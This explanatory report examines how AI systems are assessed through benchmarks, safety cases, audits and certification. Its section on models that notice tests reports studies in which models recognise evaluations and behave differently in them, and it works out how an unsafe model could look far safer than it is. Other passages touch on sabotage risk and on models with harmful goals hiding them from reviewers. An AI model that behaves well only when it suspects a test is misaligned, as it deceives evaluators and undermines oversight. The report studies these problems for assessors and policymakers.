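A developer can also get an inflated score without seeing any questions, by taking a test many times and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

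The versions presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing among them would be real. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the paper and argued that it was not unfair for one developer to submit more models than another. That may be a reasonable answer to rivals, but a buyer still needs to know how many versions a developer tried to get its score. Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. Data on what voters like can help a developer train a model to win votes.

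### Safety scores and general ability

A model's safety score can rise because the model has become more capable in general, rather than because its developer worked on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues argued this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined results from standard knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score for each of several dozen models, then checked how closely various safety scores correlated with it. Some safety scores, including those from a popular truthfulness test, correlated very closely with capability, while others, such as some measures of social bias, did not.

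An assessor who already knows how capable a model is learns nothing from a safety score that tracks capability exactly. But a hospital that wants truthful answers may not care whether they come from safety research or from a bigger model. The correlation across models doesn't prove that greater capability causes higher safety scores, because the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training.

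The models in that study are now old, and more recent results suggest that safety doesn't improve uniformly as models get better. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It also reports studies in which training to improve one quality, such as fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A single safety grade can hide such trade-offs. MLCommons has since published a draft test, built on the original AILuminate, of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards.

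### Models that notice a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. Chow reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, 2026).

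In the worst case, this would make a safety test almost useless. Suppose an unsafe model would do something harmful in 10% of real situations but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will do harm in only 0.4% of them and appear 25 times safer than it is.

However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In auditing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 43% of the transcripts, this text indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

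In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six of the company's models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the test's purpose changed them substantially, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions.

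This is evidence against the idea that models behave well whenever they think somebody is checking. It gives assessors little reassurance, though, because a model may pass when it shouldn't if it guesses the purpose of a test correctly, or fail when it should pass if it guesses wrong. Models from other developers could also respond differently. Fixed public suites are probably the most exposed, because a model may have read about them in training and can recognise the format even if the questions are new.

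### Do people drop saturated suites?

ARC Prize replaces its tests. Four teams passed the 85% target on the older ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, which ended that competition, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The foundation aims to measure what the best models still can't do, so a saturated test is of little use to it, but developers and buyers use tests for other purposes.

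The study by Akhtar and colleagues suggests that many saturated benchmarks stay in use. They reviewed 61 reports from major developers and found 190 benchmarks. A benchmark from these reports had to appear in at least five of them to be included, yet nearly half of the final 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Saturated benchmarks were also not noticeably less common in the reports than others. This evidence is limited because the reports go back to 2022, and some may predate a benchmark's saturation. The five-report minimum also excludes benchmarks that developers tried and quickly dropped, so the study can't show how often that happens.

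According to the cost hypothesis, developers keep running a saturated suite because doing so is cheap. Once the code exists, another run may cost less than deciding whether to stop. Readers also know the suite and can use it to compare the new model with older ones. If the hypothesis is right, we would expect developers to keep cheap saturated suites and drop expensive ones. A developer might keep running a $60 test for years after every model passes it, but would probably stop paying $26,000 for a test that no longer distinguished its model from others.

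Developers may also fear that leaving out a familiar score would look suspicious, which is closer to the legitimacy explanation. If so, they would keep expensive suites too. Comparing developers' reports before and after saturation, along with the cost of each run, could distinguish the two explanations, but Akhtar and colleagues didn't collect costs. Inspect and AILuminate can't yet be used to test them either, because both date from 2024 and haven't reached the five-year threshold for survival.

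A shared evaluation suite can keep saving money after it can no longer rank the best models. This is a problem for buyers who treat a 99% score as a reason to choose one leading model over another, but it matters less to buyers who only want to rule out bad models.

A saturated test can still work as a minimum bar. ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the strongest systems well, but a tiny model with 76 million parameters scored only about 36% on its public leaderboard, compared with 91% for the winner on the private one. A hospital might well consider a small, cheap model that runs on its own computers, and a test that every famous model passes could show that the small model isn't good enough. The same test can catch a fault in a new version of a product. If a product scored 99% in March and 90% after an update in June, somebody should find out why before anyone uses the updated version.

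Akhtar and colleagues similarly say that saturation is welcome if it reflects real mastery of the task. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 look like mastery, since the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A high score doesn't count as mastery if the test was leaked, or if the model behaves well only when it recognises the test, because then the models that most ought to fail might pass.

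A minimum bar must also cover how people will use the product. A model could pass AILuminate's ordinary prompts and still give dangerous answers to someone who sets out to trick it. Developers seem to recognise that fixed tests alone aren't enough. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests for known risks, monitoring models during training and use, and running audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

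A sound minimum bar can be worth its cost even though it gives an assessor little information on average. If 99% of models pass, the result carries at most 0.08 bits, out of a possible 1. At $60 a run, checking 100 models costs $6,000. If one of them fails and would have done $100,000 of damage, the testing has prevented a loss more than 16 times its cost.

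## Reusable safety cases

A developer whose model meets a minimum requirement still has to explain why meeting it makes the model safe enough for a particular use. A safety case sets out that explanation so that other people can look for flaws in it. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries, including aerospace and car-making, have since done the same. Researchers began adapting them to the most advanced AI models in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

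Experts usually write each safety case from scratch for a single system. This is slow work when a developer releases a new model every few months, so several groups have looked for parts they can reuse.

### A small safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. It breaks this claim into specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a model might help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

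Nobody can test whether an AI model could help attack a power station by trying it on a working one, so the developer substitutes puzzles in which players break into practice systems. This makes sense only if the puzzles require the same skills as real attacks. Goemans and colleagues write such assumptions into the safety case as "side-claims". They also record "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

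Suppose a developer finds that apprentices working alone solve 40% of the puzzles and non-experts working with Model A solve 15%. The developer then builds Model B and wants to reuse the safety case.

| Part of the case | Content for Model A | Can the developer reuse it for Model B? |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Model A poses no unacceptable cyber risk when people use it through the developer's servers | The wording, but not the conclusion |
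| Sub-claim | Model A doesn't make non-experts as effective as apprentices | The wording, but not the conclusion |
| Evidence about people | Apprentices solve 40% of the puzzles | Yes, unless apprentices now have better tools |
| Evidence about the model | Non-experts with Model A solve 15% | No |
| Assumption about the puzzles | They require the same skills as real attacks | Usually, unless Model B saw the answers in training |
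| Assumption about the testing | Testers got the best possible work out of Model A | No, because Model B may do better with different tools |
| Assumption about access | Outsiders can't copy the model and retrain it | Only if the developer protects Model B equally well |

If choosing the dangers, writing the puzzles and testing the apprentices took 800 hours, and testing the non-experts took 200, the second case takes 200 hours instead of 1,000. But nearly everything an assessor can learn about Model B comes from those 200 hours. Reuse reduces the preparation time, but it doesn't make the old test results apply to the new model.

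### Templates with blanks

The cyber argument is a template, so other developers can keep its structure and fill in their own dangers, tests and results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider set of templates based on a review of 112 studies. It matches types of claim with suitable reasoning and evidence. For instance, a claim that a system is no worse than an existing one needs a comparison under equivalent conditions and an explanation of why the existing system is a reasonable standard.

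Templates save developers the work of designing an argument. They also save assessors time, since someone who has read one completed template knows where to look in the next. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released a similar template for company-wide safety procedures that anyone can use for free. It includes example language and placeholders.

The assumption that the template's argument suits the system is the most likely to fail first. The cyber template works only for models that lack the relevant skills. In 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at cybersecurity tasks, so the developer of such a model would need a different argument. Goemans and colleagues mention two: that safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm. Their template became unsuitable for some leading models in less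 than two years, although developers of weaker models can still use it.

Developers can also fill in a template incorrectly. Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for a government contract. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the claim in the safety case is that a person and the AI are at least as consistent with each other as two people are. On 200 invented bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it.

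The template requires the difference between the inconsistency rates with and without the AI to stay within a set limit, which was 5% in this trial. The difference was −0.2 percentage points, but Lee and colleagues entered 2.8%, the whole rate with the AI. Although the system passes either way, a 5-point limit on the difference would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, while a limit on the rate itself would cap it at 5%. Readers can spot this error because the template has separate places for the difference and the limit. A more serious weakness is that the template cannot reveal when a person and an AI agree on the wrong supplier, however carefully someone completes it.

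### Finished components

Engineers can also insert a completed argument about one component into the safety case for a larger system. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, has a procedure for this called the "safety element out of context". A chip maker can develop a chip before knowing which car will contain it. The chip maker writes down its assumptions about the car, such as how quickly another part will cut the power after a fault, and bases its safety argument on them.

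Each car maker compares the assumptions in the chip maker's safety argument with its own design. If one doesn't hold, somebody has to change the car or the chip, or show that the mismatch is harmless. This way the chip maker avoids writing a new argument for every customer, and car makers don't have to examine the chip from scratch.

Assumptions about a system's surroundings are the most likely to fail first. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal speed early in flight. Ariane 5's higher speed produced a number too large for part of the software to handle, and the guidance system shut down.

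A safety case that depends on many assumptions can fail in a new system even if each assumption is likely to hold. If a component's case depends on ten independent assumptions, and each has a 97% chance of holding in the new system, the chance that all ten hold is about 74%.

AI developers could use components in the same way. A vendor that builds hospital software on another company's model would save a lot of work if it could insert the model developer's safety case into its own. Lee and colleagues favour this kind of modular design but explain why it is difficult. A model's behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and data around it. Its developer may also update it without the vendor's agreement, whereas a car maker knows that the chip in the car is the one it checked.

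Feakins and colleagues object to splitting up the safety case for an advanced model. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", covering the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. This objection is strong for parts that interact closely, but weaker for parts such as a data centre's locks and guards. A single argument about that physical security could cover every model stored there, at least until a model becomes valuable enough to attract better-equipped thieves.

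### Last year's case

Updating last year's safety case can save the most work, because the developer revises only what has changed and the assessor can concentrate on the revisions. This approach assumes that the developer knows about every change that matters. With AI, that assumption is often the first to fail, because extra training can give a model abilities that nobody planned.

In Lee and colleagues' template for updates, the developer shows that it followed a controlled process, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that monitoring results remain within agreed limits.

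Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a tool fails 2% of 500 test cases and each update raises the failure rate by one percentage point. None of the increases would be statistically significant, but after five updates the tool would fail 7% of cases, which is clearly worse than the original. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal the decline.

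### The EU's rule for similar models

The European Union included a form of carry-over in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to comply with duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

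The full text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". They judge this separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" for it.
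- Its scores on tests of general and dangerous abilities are all "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, apart from negligible error. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason, to expect a material increase in risk.

| Duty | Other models | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
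| Tests by independent outsiders before release | Required, unless the developer can't find qualified testers | Not required |
| Free access for outside testers after release | Required | Not required |
| An updated report every six months | Required for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| A published summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

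The developer avoids most of the work here, but must still assess the model itself and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how the model meets the conditions. Any developer can also avoid repeating earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", even if its model does not qualify as similar.

The rule works best for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, because a new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor and so fail the second condition. The experts who led the drafting expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the AI Act's computing threshold. If they do, the savings would be much larger.

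The score condition works only if the tests can detect a difference, which a saturated test can't. The Code reduces this danger by requiring up-to-date tests.

A reference model may also have had less scrutiny than its name suggests. Normally it must have gone through the Code's full assessment, but a model released before the chapter's publication can qualify without one if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That standard is much easier to meet, especially for a developer that has done little to look for risks.

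Several models can depend on one reference model, so a flaw found in it could undermine all their safety cases at once. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. The Code doesn't expressly prevent a developer from using one similar model as the reference for the next, which could allow the same gradual decline as repeated updates.

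Other events can make an old assessment inadequate. Developers must update their reports if, for example, further training or new tools materially change what the model can do, or if a similar model is involved in a serious incident. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers use the rule, because developers explain their reasons in reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish summaries for the models that qualify.

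### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has publicly reused safety arguments from one model for another. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended that conclusion to future models within a stated scope.

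Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also covered "similar future models". METR (2026) lists the general claims behind it. One was that any model Anthropic trained in the near future under its current standard practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. The report's table of contents lists "Experience with prior models" among the grounds for this claim. Anthropic could reuse the claim for its next model, but it would have to repeat the tests and monitoring of Opus 4.6 that another claim depended on.

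The strength of that claim depends on the practices it refers to. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks for that model, but admitted that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), lists further problems from the August 2026 report, including that Anthropic once directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. An assessor who accepts a general claim about standard practices therefore needs evidence that the company followed them for each new model.

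Anthropic revises its conclusions. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under a policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic must discuss how any significantly more capable model affects its previous risk report (*Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card). The system cards (technical reports on individual models) for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 both have a section for this.

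A section on changes can make a long report easier to check. The August report is 186 pages long, and a new one appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At three minutes a page, one report takes more than nine hours to read.

But a reader who checks only the changes will miss anything that was wrong from the beginning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February report left out the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later corrected the omission and raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. The platforms already existed in February, so a list of changes since then would not have included them, and Anthropic had to recheck the original argument to find the mistake.

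### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, an aircraft whose long service seemed to prove it was safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009.

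BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that it left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these hazards was fuel reaching a very hot air duct, which he considered the likely cause of the fire. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

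Lee and colleagues describe similar reasoning for AI. In one example, a new diagnostic tool counts as safe because it shares its core design with a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. They warn that such analogies weaken as the systems become less alike. The Nimrod shows that reasoning from past success can fail even when the system stays the same, if a hazard hasn't caused an accident yet.

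Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the problem has a more basic cause than carelessness, which is confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers search for ways the system could cause harm. Reuse could make the bias worse, because the author begins with a conclusion that somebody has already accepted.

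Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage a more sceptical attitude. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. A new name might not have changed much, since the Nimrod's safety case already listed many hazards as unresolved.

Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on safety cases for advanced AI assesses whether a finished model is safe to release and neglects the earlier decisions that made it safe or dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduce risks throughout the design process, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

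The criticism of the cyber template is partly fair. Goemans and colleagues deliberately concentrate on release decisions and rely mainly on tests of the finished model. But they also require monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for dealing with new threats. The larger omission is therefore everything that happens before the final tests, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Monitoring is a more common weakness in other work. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

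Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* makes this point about both developers and outside reviewers. Feakins and colleagues inadvertently provide an example when they note that the cyber template offers evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the two. They might have missed this gap in 50 pages of ordinary prose.

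A common structure could also help assessors compare companies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that developers' safety policies differ too much for outsiders to compare easily. It calls for companies to commit to producing safety cases at set points in development and to adjust their safeguards according to what they find.

These are real advantages, but a visible gap is useful only if somebody acts on it. The Nimrod aircraft kept flying with hazards labelled "open" and "unclassified".

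### Reviewers and AI authors

There is little direct evidence on how many mistakes reviewers catch. Leveson complained in 2011 that advocates of safety cases had written a great deal about how to prepare them but very little about whether they worked. A 2006 study by William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues found logical fallacies in real safety arguments, but it didn't establish how often reviewers miss them.

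In a better experiment, researchers would insert known mistakes into several safety cases and count how many of the mistakes reviewers found. Giving half the reviewers a template and the other half ordinary prose would also test whether templates expose gaps. The researchers should include some dangers that the template doesn't mention, because a template might encourage reviewers to overlook them.

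Reviews may be more informative when they cover a report both before and after revision. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews. It recommended reading the first review because it covered the report as originally received. Readers can see what an outsider thought before Anthropic revised the text. If companies published only their final versions, readers couldn't tell whether the first draft was sound or had been fixed in response to reviewers.

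AI could make safety cases much cheaper to write. Lee and colleagues propose software that assembles a draft from a developer's risk assessments and test results, then updates it after each round of testing. A separate program would check that the case is complete and consistent. In an early experiment, Mithila Sivakumar, Alvine Belle and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write moderately accurate safety cases that resembled existing ones. Current models should do much better.

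However, an argument can resemble a good safety case and still be false. Good writing would no longer be a sign of effort, as with the job proposals on Freelancer.com, so assessors would have to spend more of their time on the underlying tests and less on the prose.

AI may be more useful for criticizing a safety case than for writing one. A developer could ask several models to look for dangers the case omits and assumptions it leaves unsupported, which is closer to the approach Leveson recommends. Relying only on the model under assessment would be unwise, because a model with harmful goals would have a reason not to report them.

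### Too new to test for persistence

Safety cases for advanced AI are too recent to test the cost hypothesis. Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024, and Anthropic's pilot report dates from 2025, so neither can reach the five-year threshold before late 2029.

Older industries have used safety cases for decades, but often because the law requires them. Feakins and colleagues mention British regulations from 1992 that require offshore energy companies to produce them. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of what people would do voluntarily. The EU's similar-model rule is weak evidence for the same reason, since the duties behind the voluntary Code are mandatory.

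Anthropic's reports may be a better test if no law ends up requiring them. They don't yet seem to save any work, since outside assessors weren't conducting reviews of this length before. If Anthropic and other developers keep producing them into the 2030s without replacing other checks, that would be evidence against the view that an artifact must save work for both sides to last. If the reports instead shrink to a short list of changes, the work involved would be a good explanation, and assessors would have to decide how often to reread the whole argument.

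## Ways to keep a shared check cheap and informative

An assessor who can't reread every safety case can pick a few at random and examine those closely. Developers don't know whose case the assessor will pick, so all of them have a reason to be careful. The same approach works for questionnaires and audit reports, provided that getting caught cheating has serious enough consequences.

### How many to check

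Suppose a vendor gains *G* by faking evidence. An assessor examines a share *c* of vendors in depth, each examination has a chance *d* of exposing a fake, and a vendor caught faking loses *P*. The expected penalty is then *c* × *d* × *P*, and a vendor that thinks only about money will stay honest if

*c* × *d* × *P* > *G*

With a gain of $50,000, a detection rate of 80% and a penalty of $1 million, the assessor has to check more than 6.25% of vendors. If a deep examination costs $20,000, checking at this rate costs an average of about $1,250 per vendor. The required rate rises quickly as the penalty shrinks.

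| Penalty | Check rate at which a faker breaks even | Average cost per vendor |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.1% | $625 |
| $1 million | 6.25% | $1,250 |
| $200,000 | 31.25% | $6,250 |
| $62,500 | 100% | $20,000 |

If a company would lose less than $62,500 by being caught, faking pays even if the assessor examines everyone. This is a problem with start-ups, which may not have that much to lose. Customers can't count on solving it by writing a huge penalty into a small contract, because courts may refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects.

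If the penalty is large enough, random deep examinations can make a weak check more informative. In the earlier example, 98% of adequate vendors and 90% of inadequate ones passed, so the likelihood ratio was 1.09. If the threat of a deep examination deterred two thirds of the inadequate vendors who would otherwise pass by bluffing, only 30% of inadequate vendors would pass, and the ratio would rise to 3.3.

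Reuse makes deterrence harder, because a fake report that twenty customers accept might earn the vendor $1 million instead of $50,000. At a check rate of 6.25%, the penalty would then have to exceed $20 million. But twenty customers can afford a deeper check, since a $20,000 examination costs them $1,000 each. If they examine the vendor before signing, a vendor caught faking also loses the $1 million in sales, so a further penalty of just over $250,000 is enough to deter it.

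Random checks deter only vendors who know they are cheating, because a vendor that believes its tool is safe has no reason to change anything. The checks also put honest vendors at risk. If 1% of deep examinations of honest vendors lead to a false accusation, a 6.25% check rate and a $1 million penalty cost an honest vendor $625 on average. Such a vendor would probably want a right of appeal before agreeing to join.

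Careful vendors might accept these terms voluntarily if joining won them enough business. Buyers are less likely to pay voluntarily, because each benefits from checks that others pay for. A registry could collect the money from everyone and also exclude cheats from many sales at once.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors need checking too, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

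Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who is supposed to measure their pollution in three seasons. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories chose their auditors and paid them, about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

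The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
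- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that would attract little attention. Of their readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

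Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report a reading within the limit. The new system reduced this gap by about 80%. We can roughly convert these results into likelihood ratios if we assume that auditors passed every reading truly within the limit and that both groups of factories had the same share of violations. About 44% of the colleges' readings were violations, so auditors must have passed about 65% of violations under the old system and about 12% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a pass therefore rose from 1.5 to about 8.

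Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters cut back. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

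More checking was not enough by itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes another part of the project, which doubled government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Higher pay alone probably would not have helped, since auditors could have kept the extra money and kept inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

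Some AI audits would suit this system because a second tester can rerun an evaluation on the same version of a model, which is probably easier than sampling a chimney again ten days later. A judgement about whether a company takes safety seriously is much harder to repeat. Auditors also need time to learn how complex systems work, so assigning them for several years might be better than changing them every year.

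The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, by a very tentative estimate, produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. The auditors were paid with money raised for the study. The factories would have had little reason to pay for the new system, since they were giving up cheap and lenient reports for the benefit of people who lived nearby. Factory owners had already gone to court to end the audits. The regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015, so if the system has survived since then, it is because factories are required to comply.

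An AI vendor might join a similar scheme voluntarily if customers paid more for a report from an auditor the vendor had not chosen. Careless vendors would hire auditors outside the scheme. That is fine as long as customers notice who chose the auditor, but many SOC 2 customers don't open the report.

### Different depths for different risks

A hospital buying scheduling software needs less evidence than a government worried about a model that could help build weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies that develop the most advanced models.

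| Level | Time | Rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Sloppy practices and cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs |
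| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new ways to evade detection |

The costs are loose estimates, and nobody could carry out a level 4 audit when the paper appeared in January 2026. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and would benefit if developers bought more audits.

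If fifty business customers split the cost of a level 1 audit, the lowest level, each would pay an affordable $6,000 to $12,000. But they would rely heavily on what the developer told the auditor, so the audit would mostly catch honest mistakes, and a customer who suspects the developer of lying would learn little from it.

Assessors could limit the cost by giving every developer a level 1 audit and a randomly chosen few a deeper one. But if hiding a serious flaw were worth $100 million to a developer, and the assessor examined one developer in ten with an 80% chance of finding the flaw, the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 billion to deter concealment, and only a government could credibly threaten that. Auditors also need years of access to reach level 3, so they can't do it as a spot check.

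Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, for instance when a developer replaces the model. This would stop people from relying on old results, as colleges did with outdated forms in the HECVAT index, but it would also reduce the savings from reuse because customers would need new findings more often.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue for tiered certificates across the wider AI market. An independent body would award the lowest tier based on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively better evidence that a product benefits people in practice. The proposal is modelled on LEED, a four-level rating scheme for green buildings, in which a building can earn a certificate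 without doing well on every criterion.

The bottom tier's low cost is also its weakness, because a careless company can easily produce the same kinds of documents as a careful one, as Delve's templates show. The tier would be informative only if the certifier checked the claims in the documents. Partial credit also suits energy use better than safety, because good record-keeping doesn't make up for a tool that misses tumours.

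Higher tiers work only if buyers reward them. As in Spence's model, the extra profit from the top tier must be more than it costs a careful vendor but less than it costs a careless one. If buyers ask only whether a product is "certified", the top tier earns vendors nothing extra, so none will pay for it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certification will change little unless it affects purchasing, investment, insurance and regulation. Governments may provide some of that influence. In June 2026 Connecticut created a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives.

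### Cyber Essentials

The British government has run Cyber Essentials, a cheap two-tier certificate for computer security, since 2014. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control, and malware defences. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. This costs a small organisation a few hundred pounds a year. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's computers.

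The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. That would be a very large return on a few hundred pounds, but careful organisations are probably more likely to apply for certification. If the certified organisations would have made half as many claims as the others anyway, the protections reduced their claims by 84%. Selection could explain the whole difference only if uncertified organisations were 12.5 times as likely to claim for reasons unrelated to the protections. That seems unlikely, although size, industry and the type of insurance policy could all contribute.

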